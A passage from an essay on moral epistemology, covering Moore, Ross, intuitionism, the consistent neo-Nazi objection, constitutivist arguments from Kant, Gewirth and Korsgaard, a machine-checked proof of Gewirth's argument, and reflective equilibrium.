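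One definition Moore considered is that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. Suppose you know that we desire to desire fame. You can still ask whether it is good that we do. If the definition were correct, you would be asking whether the desire to desire fame is itself something we desire to desire, and nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. Moore thought any other definition would fail in the same way, because however much you know about a thing's descriptive features, you can still intelligibly ask whether it is good. He concluded that "good", like "yellow", stands for a simple idea, which can't be defined as a horse can, by listing its parts and how they fit together.

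Sidgwick had used the same argument in passing, but Moore made it central, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*. It proves less than Moore thought. People could once intelligibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was, so an open question doesn't show that goodness is something beyond natural properties. A question can also seem open because a person hasn't thought it through, as with the father and grandfather. The argument is more convincing if people who know how to use the word "good" still find the question open after plenty of reflection. That would be good evidence that the word's meaning doesn't settle what is good.

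Moore inferred that the basic principles of ethics are synthetic and that nobody can deduce them from anything else, so they must be self-evident if anyone is to know them. But in a later chapter of the book, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he warned that a claim is never true because it seems true. He denied that pleasure is the only good because the denial was evident to him, but its being evident didn't make it correct. Bedke also quotes Moore's view that any way of grasping a true claim can equally lead someone to a false one. Critics sometimes accuse intuitionists of claiming an infallible moral sense, but Moore plainly made no such claim.

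### Ross's duties

Sidgwick was looking for principles without exceptions, and the duty to keep promises has many. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee and come across a road accident on the way. If you can help the victims, you should, even if it means breaking your promise. Ross agreed, but thought that the promise still gives you a reason to meet your friend, which the victims' need outweighs. He used the term *prima facie* duty for a duty that holds unless another duty outweighs it.

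Ross listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs you have done, return favours, see that people are as happy as they deserve to be, do good, improve yourself and avoid harming others. He didn't claim the list was complete. He thought each duty is self-evident, but only to someone who is mature enough and has given it enough attention. Children learn from counting matches and beads that two and two make four, and later see that it could not be otherwise. Similarly, a person first sees that keeping particular promises is right as far as it goes, and then understands that this is in the nature of promises.

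Ross held that what you should do in a particular case is never self-evident. Duties may conflict, and there is no rule for weighing them. Any act may also have good or bad effects that nobody can foresee. Ross compared judging an act with judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some ways and not in others. So he would say you can know that your promise gives you a duty to look after the dog, but you can have only a well-founded opinion that you ought to stay.

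To show that promises matter in themselves, Ross compared two acts with almost equal results. Keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James, to whom you promised nothing. If only results mattered, you would have to break your promise, but Ross thought hardly anyone believes you must.

Ross's critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge answered with counterexamples. In one, a rich miser pretends to be poor and gets Richard to promise him $100. When Richard discovers the fraud, he seems to have no reason at all to pay, not even one that is outweighed. Ross replied that the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth, so the promise was void. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* questions this reply because such agreements don't usually require people to tell the whole truth. It suggests that Ross's opponents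 can better explain why this agreement rules out posing as a beggar, by saying that honouring fraudulent promises is generally not beneficial. Sidgwick had predicted this sort of problem, in which a principle gains enough qualifications to fit every case but may no longer seem self-evident.

Ross could only suggest further reflection to readers who did not find his principles self-evident. That is consistent with his view, but his opponents could suggest the same to him.

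### When understanding is enough

Earlier intuitionists tended to say that nobody can properly understand a self-evident claim without accepting it. That would mean Sidgwick didn't understand "I ought to keep my promises", which is hard to believe. Audi claims only that if you adequately understand a self-evident truth, you are *justified* in believing it, and that if you believe it on that basis, you know it. You might still not believe it, perhaps because you accept a theory that conflicts with it.

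The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke explains how understanding could have this effect. On his account, having a concept partly means accepting certain principles for using it. Someone who saw no reason to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" would not have the concept of "and". If a claim is implicit in the principles that define a sound concept, a belief that comes from understanding the claim must be true. "Breaking promises is wrong" might likewise be implicit in the concepts of a promise and of wrongness.

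In a 2014 paper, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau called some claims they thought self-evident "moral fixed points". Two examples are that there is something wrong with killing people for fun, and that there is something wrong with breaking a promise merely for convenience when another person is relying on it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that these are both substantive moral claims and conceptual truths, so a person who denies them has not fully grasped the concepts. In their view, a code without them wouldn't be a moral code, at least for beings like us. If they are right, someone who thinks that a promise binds only while it suits the promiser has made a conceptual mistake, and his opinion isn't just another possible starting point.

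Chudnoff raises three questions about any account of this kind: how a belief comes to be based on understanding, what understanding is, and why understanding should justify anything.

It is hard to explain how a belief can be based on understanding, because understanding a claim is not like having a premise from which to infer it, or like seeing that it is true. What you understand has to guide what you believe, not just cause you to believe it. If working out the meaning of a difficult sentence left you so tired that you agreed with it, your understanding would have caused your belief without justifying it. Audi has suggested that understanding a self-evident claim involves directly grasping the concepts and relations that help make it true, and that this tends to produce an intuition.

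It is also unclear what counts as understanding a self-evident claim. If it takes only what you need to think the thought at all, then Sidgwick had that understanding, and so do most egoists. Audi means something richer, which can take a good deal of reflection. But people can reflect well or badly, so this richer understanding may itself need justification, and self-evidence would then fail to end the demand for further justification.

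Peacocke argues that understanding a claim can justify believing it because the understanding guarantees that the belief is true. This appeals only to those who think a reliable source can justify a belief even if the believer can't tell that it is reliable. Another answer is that nobody can blame you for a belief you can't help having once you understand the claim. But the British philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that experts often dispute claims of this kind, so evidently people can understand them without believing them.

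Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, finds it odd to think that understanding a claim is enough to justify believing it. If someone asked why you believe that pleasure is better than agony, "because I understand it" would be a strange reply. That reply might work for an analytic claim, which is true because of its meaning. But to justify a synthetic claim, you need something that makes it more likely to be true, and merely understanding it doesn't do that.

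### Disagreement and Boghossian's argument

Moral philosophers have thought carefully about moral principles for centuries without converging on the self-evident ones. If understanding were enough, one would expect them to have converged.

Intuitionists can reply that some disagreements are about how much weight to give considerations that everyone recognizes. Two people may differ over whether to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, although both think the five lives count in favour and the man's death counts against. Ross never claimed such weights are self-evident. Audi can add that having justification for a belief doesn't guarantee that you will hold it, and that you can know a self-evident claim without knowing that it is self-evident. Sidgwick, for example, accepted that people should generally keep their promises. He denied only that this was evident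 without further support, and he could have been wrong about that.

These replies show that disagreement is compatible with self-evidence, but they don't help much when two thoughtful people disagree about a principle itself and each says the other has missed something. The fixed points are supposed to be too basic for such disagreement. But error theorists, who think all claims about right and wrong are false, deny all of these points, and some error theorists are experts on moral concepts. Their mistake, if it is one, does not look like denying that a vixen is female. Bedke objects that tying moral knowledge to competence with concepts implies that far too many people are incompetent. A defender could reply that philosophers strongly attached to a theory may deny what their own concepts imply. That does happen, but a defender could too easily say it about anyone who disagrees.

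In 2021, the American philosopher Paul Boghossian strengthened the case against understanding-based accounts, which hold that people can be justified in believing substantive normative principles just by understanding them. He adapted an argument from Moore, who had asked whether a definition of "good" leaves open what is good. For example, you know what a promise is and what it means to say that someone ought to do something, but those meanings don't seem to settle whether people ought to keep their promises. If so, the principle that they ought to is synthetic, and understanding it isn't enough to justify you in believing it, so part of the justification has to come from something else.

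Boghossian also asks whether people should go on using the moral concepts they have. Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk", with two rules. You may infer "A tonk B" from "A", and "B" from "A tonk B". Anyone who follows both rules can infer anything from anything, including falsehoods from truths. So if a concept is defective, a belief implicit in the rules for using it can be false. The person who thinks that promises bind only when convenient could admit that he is misusing the word "wrong", and ask why he should adopt other people's concept.

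One response is to deny that conceptual truths have to be analytic. Audi's example is that if burning someone with a red-hot poker would cause excruciating pain, this is a moral reason not to do it. He thinks the concept of a moral reason contains the concept of avoiding causing pain, although nobody would find this in a dictionary definition. This does not yet answer Boghossian, because it is unclear how one concept can contain another without making the claim analytic.

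Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since taken a different approach in work with John Bengson published in 2023 and 2024, arguing that people can grasp what certain kinds of act essentially are. They hold that someone who reflects on what it is to protect their children from lethal danger can see that there is strong moral reason to do it. Because people then reflect on kinds of act and not only on concepts, this approach fits better with the idea that the principles are synthetic, but it also means that understanding the words is no longer enough.

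Boghossian concludes that some intuitions only help people base a belief on their understanding, while others themselves justify the belief, and that substantive normative principles need the second kind.

### When a claim seems true

On the other modern account, a moral belief can be justified because it seems true to the person thinking about it. George Bealer, Michael Huemer and Chudnoff hold versions of this view, and they answer Chudnoff's three questions by analogy with perception.

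If you look out the window and the street looks wet, you normally take this at face value and believe that it is wet. Similarly, if you think about pain and it seems to you that pain is bad, you can take that at face value. You don't have to reason "it seems to me that pain is bad, so it probably is", any more than you reason about how the street looks. So it is much easier to explain how a belief can be based on a seeming than how it can be based on understanding.

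Bealer describes a seeming as a distinct kind of conscious state. It isn't a belief, because things can go on seeming true to people who know they are false. Stratton-Lake still has the intuition that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, though he knows there aren't. Some moral intuitions behave in the same way. It can seem that if someone is permitted to do a thing, it must be at least somewhat wrong for others to try to stop them, until you remember that defenders in football are supposed to stop strikers from scoring. Nor is a seeming just an inclination to believe something, since people are inclined to believe flattering things even when these don't seem true on reflection. Williamson replies to Bealer that he doesn't find any such state when he examines his own mind. That isn't decisive, because people also disagree about what they find when they examine their perceptions.

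Philosophers agree less about why a seeming should justify anything. Bealer thinks intuitions that come from understanding alone are guaranteed to be reliable, but this view faces the problem Boghossian raised, because understanding may not be enough to produce reliable intuitions about synthetic principles. Chudnoff thinks that in a genuine intuition you seem to be aware of something that makes the claim true, as you seem to be aware of the wet street itself when you see it. Huemer's answer, called phenomenal conservatism, is the simplest. He holds that whenever something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it, unless you have reason to doubt it. This principle covers sight and memory as well as ethics.

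If Huemer is right, people can be justified in relying on their moral intuitions without first proving them reliable. But new evidence can undermine that justification. If you learned that someone had slipped you a drug that makes false moral claims seem true, you should stop trusting your intuitions. Evidence that people's intuitions shift for irrelevant reasons could have a similar but weaker effect.

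Stratton-Lake concludes that intuitionists should stop talking about self-evidence. If the intuition is what justifies the belief, calling the claim self-evident adds only that a clear intuition of it is enough for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics*, Huemer and David Enoch have also dropped the notion and treat intuitions themselves as a basic source of evidence.

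### The consistent neo-Nazi

Huemer's principle applies to everyone, including people with appalling intuitions. In 2019 Williamson asked readers to imagine a neo-Nazi whose views are entirely consistent. Chudnoff reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It seems to the neo-Nazi that he ought to take part in genocide.
2. If something seems true to a person, they are justified in believing it unless they have reason to doubt it.
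3. None of the neo-Nazi's other beliefs or feelings gives him a reason to doubt it.
4. So he is justified in believing that he ought to take part in genocide.
5. If a person is justified in believing that they ought to do something, they are justified in doing it.
6. So he is justified in taking part in genocide.

Step 5 is the easiest to reject. A justified belief can be false, and arguably acting on a false moral belief can be unjustified even when holding it is justified. But rejecting step 5 still leaves step 4, which many people will find objectionable on its own.

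A defender of Huemer could instead reject step 3. The neo-Nazi has presumably heard other people say that genocide is wrong, and may sometimes pity its victims. Real people usually have some reason to doubt their views. But the person in Williamson's example feels no pity and can answer all such testimony from within his own outlook. As long as such a person is possible, the principle in step 2 implies that he would be justified, even if no one like him exists.

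Chudnoff questions whether anyone could have the intuition that he ought to take part in genocide. Nobody can have a visual experience of a round square, and there may be similar limits on what can seem true in an intuition. It is easy to imagine the claim about genocide merely striking someone as true. It is less clear that a person could seem to be aware of something that makes it true. This reply is promising but incomplete, as Chudnoff recognizes. A round square is impossible because the description contradicts itself, but "I ought to take part in genocide" is horrifying without being obviously self-contradictory, so the limit needs some other explanation.

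The remaining option is to restrict step 2 so that the source of a seeming matters. Stratton-Lake imagines a brain implant that makes a claim seem true to someone who understands it no better than before. The person seems to gain no justification. If a seeming justifies a belief only when it comes from a better understanding of the claim, the neo-Nazi's seeming probably doesn't, since it more likely comes from hatred or indoctrination. Sarah McGrath similarly suggests that the self-evident claims are those that seem true to people *because* they are true.

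Restricting the principle gives the more believable verdict on the neo-Nazi but loses much of what made Huemer's view attractive. How things seem to a person would no longer be enough to justify their belief. The neo-Nazi and his opponent might each reflect carefully and find their opposing claims equally evident, yet only one of them would be justified, and neither could tell which from the intuition alone.

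## The view that morality follows from being a rational agent

The neo-Nazi and his opponent find different moral claims evident, but both act for purposes and think about what to do. If morality followed from that alone, a philosopher could argue with either of them from a starting point they share. That starting point is harder to give up than a moral conviction, because deciding to stop being an agent is itself something an agent does.

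This kind of view is called constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivists as hoping to ground norms in aims or standards that are constitutive of action, which means roughly that nothing counts as an action without them. Games also have constitutive aims and rules. If you push chess pieces around to make a pretty pattern, you aren't playing chess, but you haven't done anything wrong, because nobody has to play chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, concludes that constitutivists have to show both that moral norms follow from what is constitutive of agency and that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional.

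### Kant's test of universal law

Kant tried to find the basic principle of morality without assuming that any particular goal is worth pursuing. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. If there are moral requirements, they bind every rational being, whatever that being happens to want.
2. A requirement that depended on a particular goal, such as becoming rich, would bind only those who had the goal.
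3. So moral requirements can't get their authority from any such goal.
4. With all such goals set aside, nothing is left to guide the will except the form of a law, which is that it holds for everyone.
5. So you should act only on maxims that you can will to be universal laws.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a man who needs to borrow money. He knows he can't repay it, but nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and his would be "I will make a false promise in order to get money." He should ask what would happen if everyone in need acted on this maxim. Nobody would believe such promises, so his own wouldn't get him the money. He would be willing a world in which false promises don't work while relying on one to work.

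Kant's objection is that the man's plan contradicts itself. It doesn't depend on whether a world without trust would be unpleasant, or on whether the man would like other people to behave this way, which is the Golden Rule's test. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction this is, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) describes three answers. On the first, false promises would be inconceivable in a world where the practice of promising had collapsed. On the second, the universal law would conflict with purposes that rational beings have by nature. On the third, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard favour, the action would no longer achieve its purpose.

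Olson prefers this practical reading because it also covers violence. Killing doesn't depend on a practice of promising, so a world of universal murder is easy to conceive. But suppose you murder a rival candidate to get and keep a job. If everyone with that aim did the same, somebody would murder you for the job, and you wouldn't keep it for long.

Kant gives a different argument against refusing to help people. A world where nobody helps anyone is conceivable, but Kant thinks nobody could will it, because everyone will need help at some point. Olson's version assumes that nobody stays alive without some help and that you have to be alive to will anything. It yields only a duty to help someone at some time, whereas the duty not to make false promises applies on every occasion.

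Olson turned the example of the promise into a formal proof. The proof takes Kant's universal law test as an axiom and uses three factual premises: that someone else also wants money to travel, that a promise to repay gets you money only if the lender believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The last premise is much too strong, since banks keep lending even though some borrowers lie. Taken literally, it implies that a single liar anywhere would stop every promise from working, so even an honest promise to repay would fail the test. Olson recognizes that promising survives occasional breaches and suggests replacing "all" and "some" with words like "most". That would probably fix the example, but the proof would still assume Kant's test without giving any reason to accept it.

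Kant's argument for the test has a gap near the end. A principle can apply to everyone without being one Kant would accept, such as "Everyone should pursue their own interests." An egoist can accept this principle without caring whether his own plans would still work if everyone adopted them. Kant needs to explain why this egoist has misunderstood what it is to follow a law.

The test also gives strange results. Suppose you eat out on Mondays because restaurants are quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quiet dinner went out on Mondays, Mondays would be noisy, so on the practical reading your plan is immoral. You could avoid this by redescribing the maxim as "I will eat out when it is quiet", but a murderer could redescribe his maxim too. Olson notes that "destroying a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder and might pass. To rule it out, we need a way to tell which features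 of an action matter, and it is hard to see how the bare idea of a universal law could provide that.

### Deriving "ought" from the nature of reason

Marshall (2022), in *Kant's derivation of the moral 'ought' from a metaphysical 'is'*, argues that Kant completely rejected the gap between "is" and "ought", which most readers think he accepted. On this reading, "you ought to stay with the dog" means that your reason alone can move you to stay, and would if nothing else influenced you. Your duty is then a fact about the forces that move you, with reason pulling you towards staying and the holiday pulling you away.

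Kant gives some support for this in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he writes that an "ought" means that the action would certainly take place if reason completely determined the will. This also explains why Kant thought imperatives don't apply to God. A perfect will has no contrary desires, so there is no difference between what it ought to do and what it does.

Marshall thinks the reading makes sense of another puzzling claim, that freedom and morality imply each other. If being free means that your reason can determine your will in this way, and "ought" claims describe the same power, then each follows from the other by analysis.

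Deriving morality from rational agency would be circular if "reason" meant the ability to recognize what one ought to do. Marshall therefore argues that Kant's ideas of reason, the will and freedom are all non-normative, meaning that none of them includes a claim about what one ought to do. Marshall aims to show that this reading is defensible and doesn't try to rule out other readings.

If this is correct, Kant's ethics breaks Hume's Law, but that wouldn't help anyone work out their duties from ordinary observations. Marshall agrees that Kant saw a gap between moral judgments and empirical descriptions. The definition of "ought" doesn't tell you what reason would make you do, either. You could accept the definition and still need the test of universal law to find out whether to stay with the dog.

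A sceptic can ask why it matters what reason alone would make a person do. This is a version of Moore's open question, so it isn't decisive. Kant thought a concept could contain others that we think of only confusedly, and a correct analysis of such a concept might seem doubtful at first. But the sceptic's question doesn't look confused, and people who accept the analysis need to explain why the question seems so reasonable.

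### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a moral principle from a more modest starting point, the fact that people do things on purpose. The argument appeared in *Reason and Morality* (1978). It is meant to work for anyone who goes through it in the first person, and the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* comes to this:

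1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in my purposes, whatever they are.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that other people should not interfere with them.
6. So I must claim a right to them.
7. My ground for claiming this right is just that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

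"Good" in the second line means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards the person has. A burglar who tries to get into your house regards getting in as good in this sense. Freedom is control over what you do through your own unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, but also includes not being the victim of theft or broken promises, and having things like education and self-esteem that help you achieve more. Gewirth concluded that everyone should act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. His argument explains what you owe the friend you made a promise to more easily than what you owe the dog.

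If the argument works, the neo-Nazi contradicts himself whenever he acts, even if the rest of his views are consistent. Pointing this out would be a much better reply than saying his intuitions are mistaken.

Gewirth was aware of Hume's Law. He argued that each agent must, from his own point of view, *claim* rights because of the value he already places on his purposes, rather than that people have rights because they are agents. Each line of the argument after the first is therefore about what the agent must accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, Gewirth's conclusion is that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference because, in his view, a rational agent ought to do whatever he logically must accept that he ought to do.

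The disputed step is the one from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them. Gewirth argues that if I don't claim the right, I am treating it as acceptable for others to leave me without things I regard as indispensable. But I could refuse to go without them and still not claim a right to them. If two castaways have only enough water for one, each can fight for it without having to think that the other is doing wrong by reaching for the bottle.

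The trouble is that "should" is ambiguous in "other people should not interfere". It might mean only that my purposes will go better if they don't. That follows from my needs, but generalizing it shows only that every agent can say the same about his own purposes. Or it might mean that other people have a reason to leave me alone. Generalizing that would give a moral conclusion, but that claim doesn't follow from my needs without some explanation of why my needs should matter to them.

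Gewirth accepted that the claim starts out as merely prudential, made in the agent's own interest. He thought it becomes moral when the agent sees that everyone else has the same ground for it. But a clear-headed burglar can agree that you have as good a ground for wanting him to stay out of your house as he has for wanting you to stay out of his, without accepting that your ground gives him a reason to stay out.

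### Checking Gewirth's argument by computer

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by explicit logical rules. Their first version proved that each agent must hold "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof of the stronger conclusion that each agent must hold that every agent has this right. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second, according to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019).

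Some of the premises are Gewirth's own: agents regard their purposes as good, whatever they need for a good purpose is also good for them, and they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. These weren't enough. To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to assume, in plain words, that:

- anyone who is an agent is one essentially, so that others must also recognize them as an agent;
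- if something is possible, and is good for an agent more or less by definition, then it ought to be the case;
- if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible as things stand;
- somebody interferes with a thing exactly when it is not possible as things stand.

They define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it. With this definition, the proof is short. My freedom and well-being are good for me by definition, so I ought to have them. If I ought to have them, it ought to be possible for me to have them, which means that nobody ought to interfere with them. I therefore have a right to them, as they define a right.

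The argument depends mostly on the assumption that takes us from "good" to "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as an instrumental obligation from an agent's own point of view, and say it was the weakest premise they had found that would make the proof work. But in the formal version, the "ought" isn't tied to any particular agent. The premise covers what is good for any agent, and is supposed to hold from everyone's standpoint. So if I accept it, I already accept that what is necessarily good for you ought to be the case, which is what the burglar and the castaways can deny.

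The assumption about interference also oddly implies that whenever I can't have freedom and well-being, somebody is interfering with me, even if the cause is an illness such as appendicitis. This looks like a simplification that better axioms could avoid, and it isn't a good reason to reject Gewirth's argument.

The program also found that the premises are consistent, by constructing a model with one individual and two possible situations. Consistent premises can still be false. Isabelle would check proofs just as well if they assumed that whatever pleases the strongest person ought to happen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with others. The formalization is useful mainly because it replaces a vague worry about a missing step with a definite premise to argue about.

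### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, gave another argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It begins with the fact that human beings can step back from their desires. A dog that wants a biscuit goes for it, but a person who wants to go on a holiday can ask whether that desire is a reason to go. The person then has to endorse the desire or reject it, and needs some standard for deciding.

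Korsgaard thinks the standard comes from a practical identity, which is a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. You might think of yourself as a good friend, a parent or a doctor. If you value being a good friend, you have a reason to stay with the dog, and leaving would mean being untrue to yourself. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. To act at all, I have to treat some of my desires as reasons.
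2. I can do so only if I value some practical identity.
3. Most of my identities are accidents of my life, and I could give them up.
4. But I need to have some identity or other, because I am a human being who needs reasons to act.
5. So in treating any of my identities as a source of reasons, I am valuing my own humanity.
6. So if I act at all, I must value my humanity.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to reflect and choose for reasons. The step from needing an identity to valuing humanity is less secure than it looks. Someone who is ill values medicine because of the illness, but doesn't value the illness. Korsgaard can answer that humanity is different because, on her view, our choices make things valuable, whereas illness only makes medicine useful. This answer will not persuade someone who thinks friendship was worth having before anybody chose it.

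Even if I must value my own humanity, it doesn't yet follow that I must value yours. Consistency requires me to admit only that you must value yours. Korsgaard accepts that this isn't enough, because it gives each of us reasons only about our own humanity. Gewirth's argument has the same gap, so another appeal to consistency won't close it.

Korsgaard tries to close this gap by arguing that reasons are public. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. If reasons are essentially shareable, then none are purely private. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard thinks you can't hear this as mere noise. You would think your tormentor had a reason to stop, so you have to see that you have one too.

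Many people do respond to such a question this way, but you can understand a reason without sharing it. If your chess opponent moves her queen to trap your king, you understand why she did it, and you have no reason to help her. It would take a further argument to show that understanding a stranger's pain gives you a reason to help.

G. A. Cohen raised a different difficulty in a reply in the same book. A Mafioso may live by a code of strength and honour and feel that he would lose himself if he broke it, so his reflection seems to oblige him to do terrible things. Korsgaard answered that his obligation is real, but that if he reflected far enough he would give up the identity behind it, because that identity conflicts with the value of humanity. Her answer depends on the argument that reflection commits us to valuing other people's humanity, which not all constructivists accept.

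### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch objected in 2006 that these arguments would fail even if morality did follow from agency. Constitutivists were then discussing Korsgaard's later idea that every action aims at self-constitution, or making yourself into a unified agent. Enoch imagined someone who replies (as quoted by Ferrero), "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" This person is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions and to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the constitutive aim.

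The objection relies on a comparison with chess. You can't show that I ought to try to checkmate you just by pointing out that if I don't try, I'm not playing chess. I need a reason to play chess, and the rules don't provide one. If agency is similar, people need a reason to be agents before its standards bind them. That reason would have to come from outside agency, so the nature of agency couldn't be the ultimate source of what we ought to do.

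Ferrero understands agency broadly, as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. Drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, he replies that agency is inescapable in two ways. First, people act as agents whenever they take part in any other activity, such as chess or burglary. Second, you can't stop being an agent to ask whether agency is worth it, the way you can stop playing chess to ask whether chess is worth playing, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do.

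So if the shmagent really wants an answer, he is already an agent. Something that didn't care about reasons at all could make the same sounds as Enoch's shmagent, but it wouldn't be raising an objection. Ferrero compares it to a parrot taught to recite the words. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or killing themselves, but a person deciding whether to do so is still looking for good enough reasons, and so is still an agent.

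Enoch had anticipated this reply. The shmagent can admit that he cannot leave the game and say that he plays it "half-heartedly", without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero doubts that this is possible. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint might make only legal moves while caring only about staying alive, but he is pretending to play chess. People pretend intentionally and for reasons, so anyone who tried to pretend to be an agent would be one.

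I think Ferrero is right that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to come in.

A more careful critic could accept this and still ask whether the aims he can't help having are any good. Being unable to stop doing something doesn't normally show that it is worth doing well. Ferrero accepts that agency might fail to justify itself when agents reflect on it, and that his reply answers the shmagent but not every kind of sceptic.

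Other constitutivists think they don't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Similar claims are plausible in other cases. A man who became a father by accident may have had no reason to become one, but he still has reasons to feed his child. The comparison gives constitutivists only limited support, because most people already think that children matter, and would not explain the father's reasons by saying that feeding children is part of the definition of fatherhood.

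Even if agency is inescapable, it may be too thin to support morality, since burglars and the neo-Nazi also respond to reasons. A richer conception of agency, such as Korsgaard's self-constitution, might support more moral conclusions, but it is less obviously inescapable. Ferrero allows that a shmagent could fairly challenge a particular theory's conception of agency, and he does not try to derive any moral norms from the broad conception. Constitutivists need a single conception broad enough to include everyone who deliberates and rich enough to establish how they should treat each other.

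### Whether "I am an agent" is a descriptive premise

"I am an agent" seems to be a descriptive claim. It means that I act for purposes and consider reasons, not that I should. "I regard my purpose as good" is descriptive too, because in saying it I report my evaluation without endorsing it. If these are the only premises, an argument that ends with "I ought to respect your freedom" is an attempt to get an "ought" from an "is".

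On Marshall's reading, Kant would accept this and call the inference a good one. Gewirth instead starts from the evaluation itself. When I act, I value my purpose, rather than merely observing that I value it, as a psychologist might. The argument then has an evaluative premise, so Hume's Law doesn't rule it out. But an outside observer can conclude only that I am committed to certain claims. To conclude that the claims are correct, the observer needs Gewirth's further principle that agents ought to do whatever they must accept that they ought to do, which is itself a claim about what people ought to do.

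It is also unclear whether reflection alone can tell me that I am an agent. I seem to know it by noticing that I am deliberating. Introspection arguably counts as experience, as Michael DePaul and Amelia Hicks observe in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the same subject as Chudnoff's. If it does, my knowledge of my own duties would be partly a posteriori. A constitutivist could still claim to know a priori that if anyone is an agent, they must respect other agents. Knowing this doesn't require introspection, just as knowing that all triangles have three sides doesn't require finding a triangle.

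The premise is unlike most descriptive claims, because nobody who is wondering what to do can sensibly deny it. It resembles "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic that the American philosopher David Kaplan designed for sentences like this. The neo-Nazi therefore can't dismiss the premise as his opponent's prejudice. But he can accept it and keep his politics unless someone can show him why other people's needs, and not only his own, give him reasons to act.

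## The view that moral beliefs are justified by fitting together

Defenders of reflective equilibrium start with the moral beliefs people already have and try to improve them by comparing them with each other, with general principles and with whatever else people know. They don't look for a premise that the neo-Nazi and everyone else must accept. Any belief can be revised, and none has to support all the others.

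### From logic to ethics

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this procedure in 1955, to answer the question of what justifies the rules of logic. People justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and Goodman argued that the rules are justified by fitting the inferences people are willing to accept. Suppose you believe that whatever has always happened will go on happening. You have always woken up in the morning, so your rule implies that you will never die. You can't accept that, so you amend the rule. In other cases you keep the rule and give up the inference. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row may feel sure that black is due, until he notices that this conflicts with a rule he won't give up, that past spins don't affect the next one. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä recount, Goodman admitted that this kind of justification is circular, but he thought the circle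 was virtuous.

Rawls had already outlined something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to collect the moral judgments of competent people and look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts. A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but has to know the facts of the case, be willing to reconsider, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls did not define competence by the verdicts a judge reaches, because then the judges' agreement could not support the principles. He also left out verdicts a judge had reached by consciously applying an ethical principle, because nobody can fairly test a principle against verdicts it produced.

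Even in this early version, a principle could overturn a judgment. People often blame a person for a trait that person would have had no matter what they chose. When someone points out that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for such traits, those doing the blaming may decide that the rule is right and the blame was a mistake.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls dropped the panel of judges and counted only the views of the author and the reader. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. If their choice clashed with a firm conviction, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, the author or reader could change the description of the choice or give up the conviction. Rawls called such convictions "provisional fixed points".

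Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, gave the method its standard form in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, published in 1979. He thought people who work only with judgments and principles will struggle to justify either, unless they give one a special status by calling the judgments intuitions or the principles self-evident. To avoid this, he added background theories, such as theories of what a person is. Rawls thought people are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one doesn't make up for a harm to another. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people matter less, so one person's gain might compensate for another's loss, much as a holiday next month can make up for overwork now. Parfit's view makes it more plausible to add up well-being across people, as utilitarians do when they say we should produce as much of it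 as possible.

### The steps of the method

The following steps adapt a recipe in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007):

1. List your moral judgments, both about particular cases and about morality in general.
2. Set aside those you made in conditions likely to distort them.
3. Propose principles that would explain the ones that remain.
4. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one or the other.
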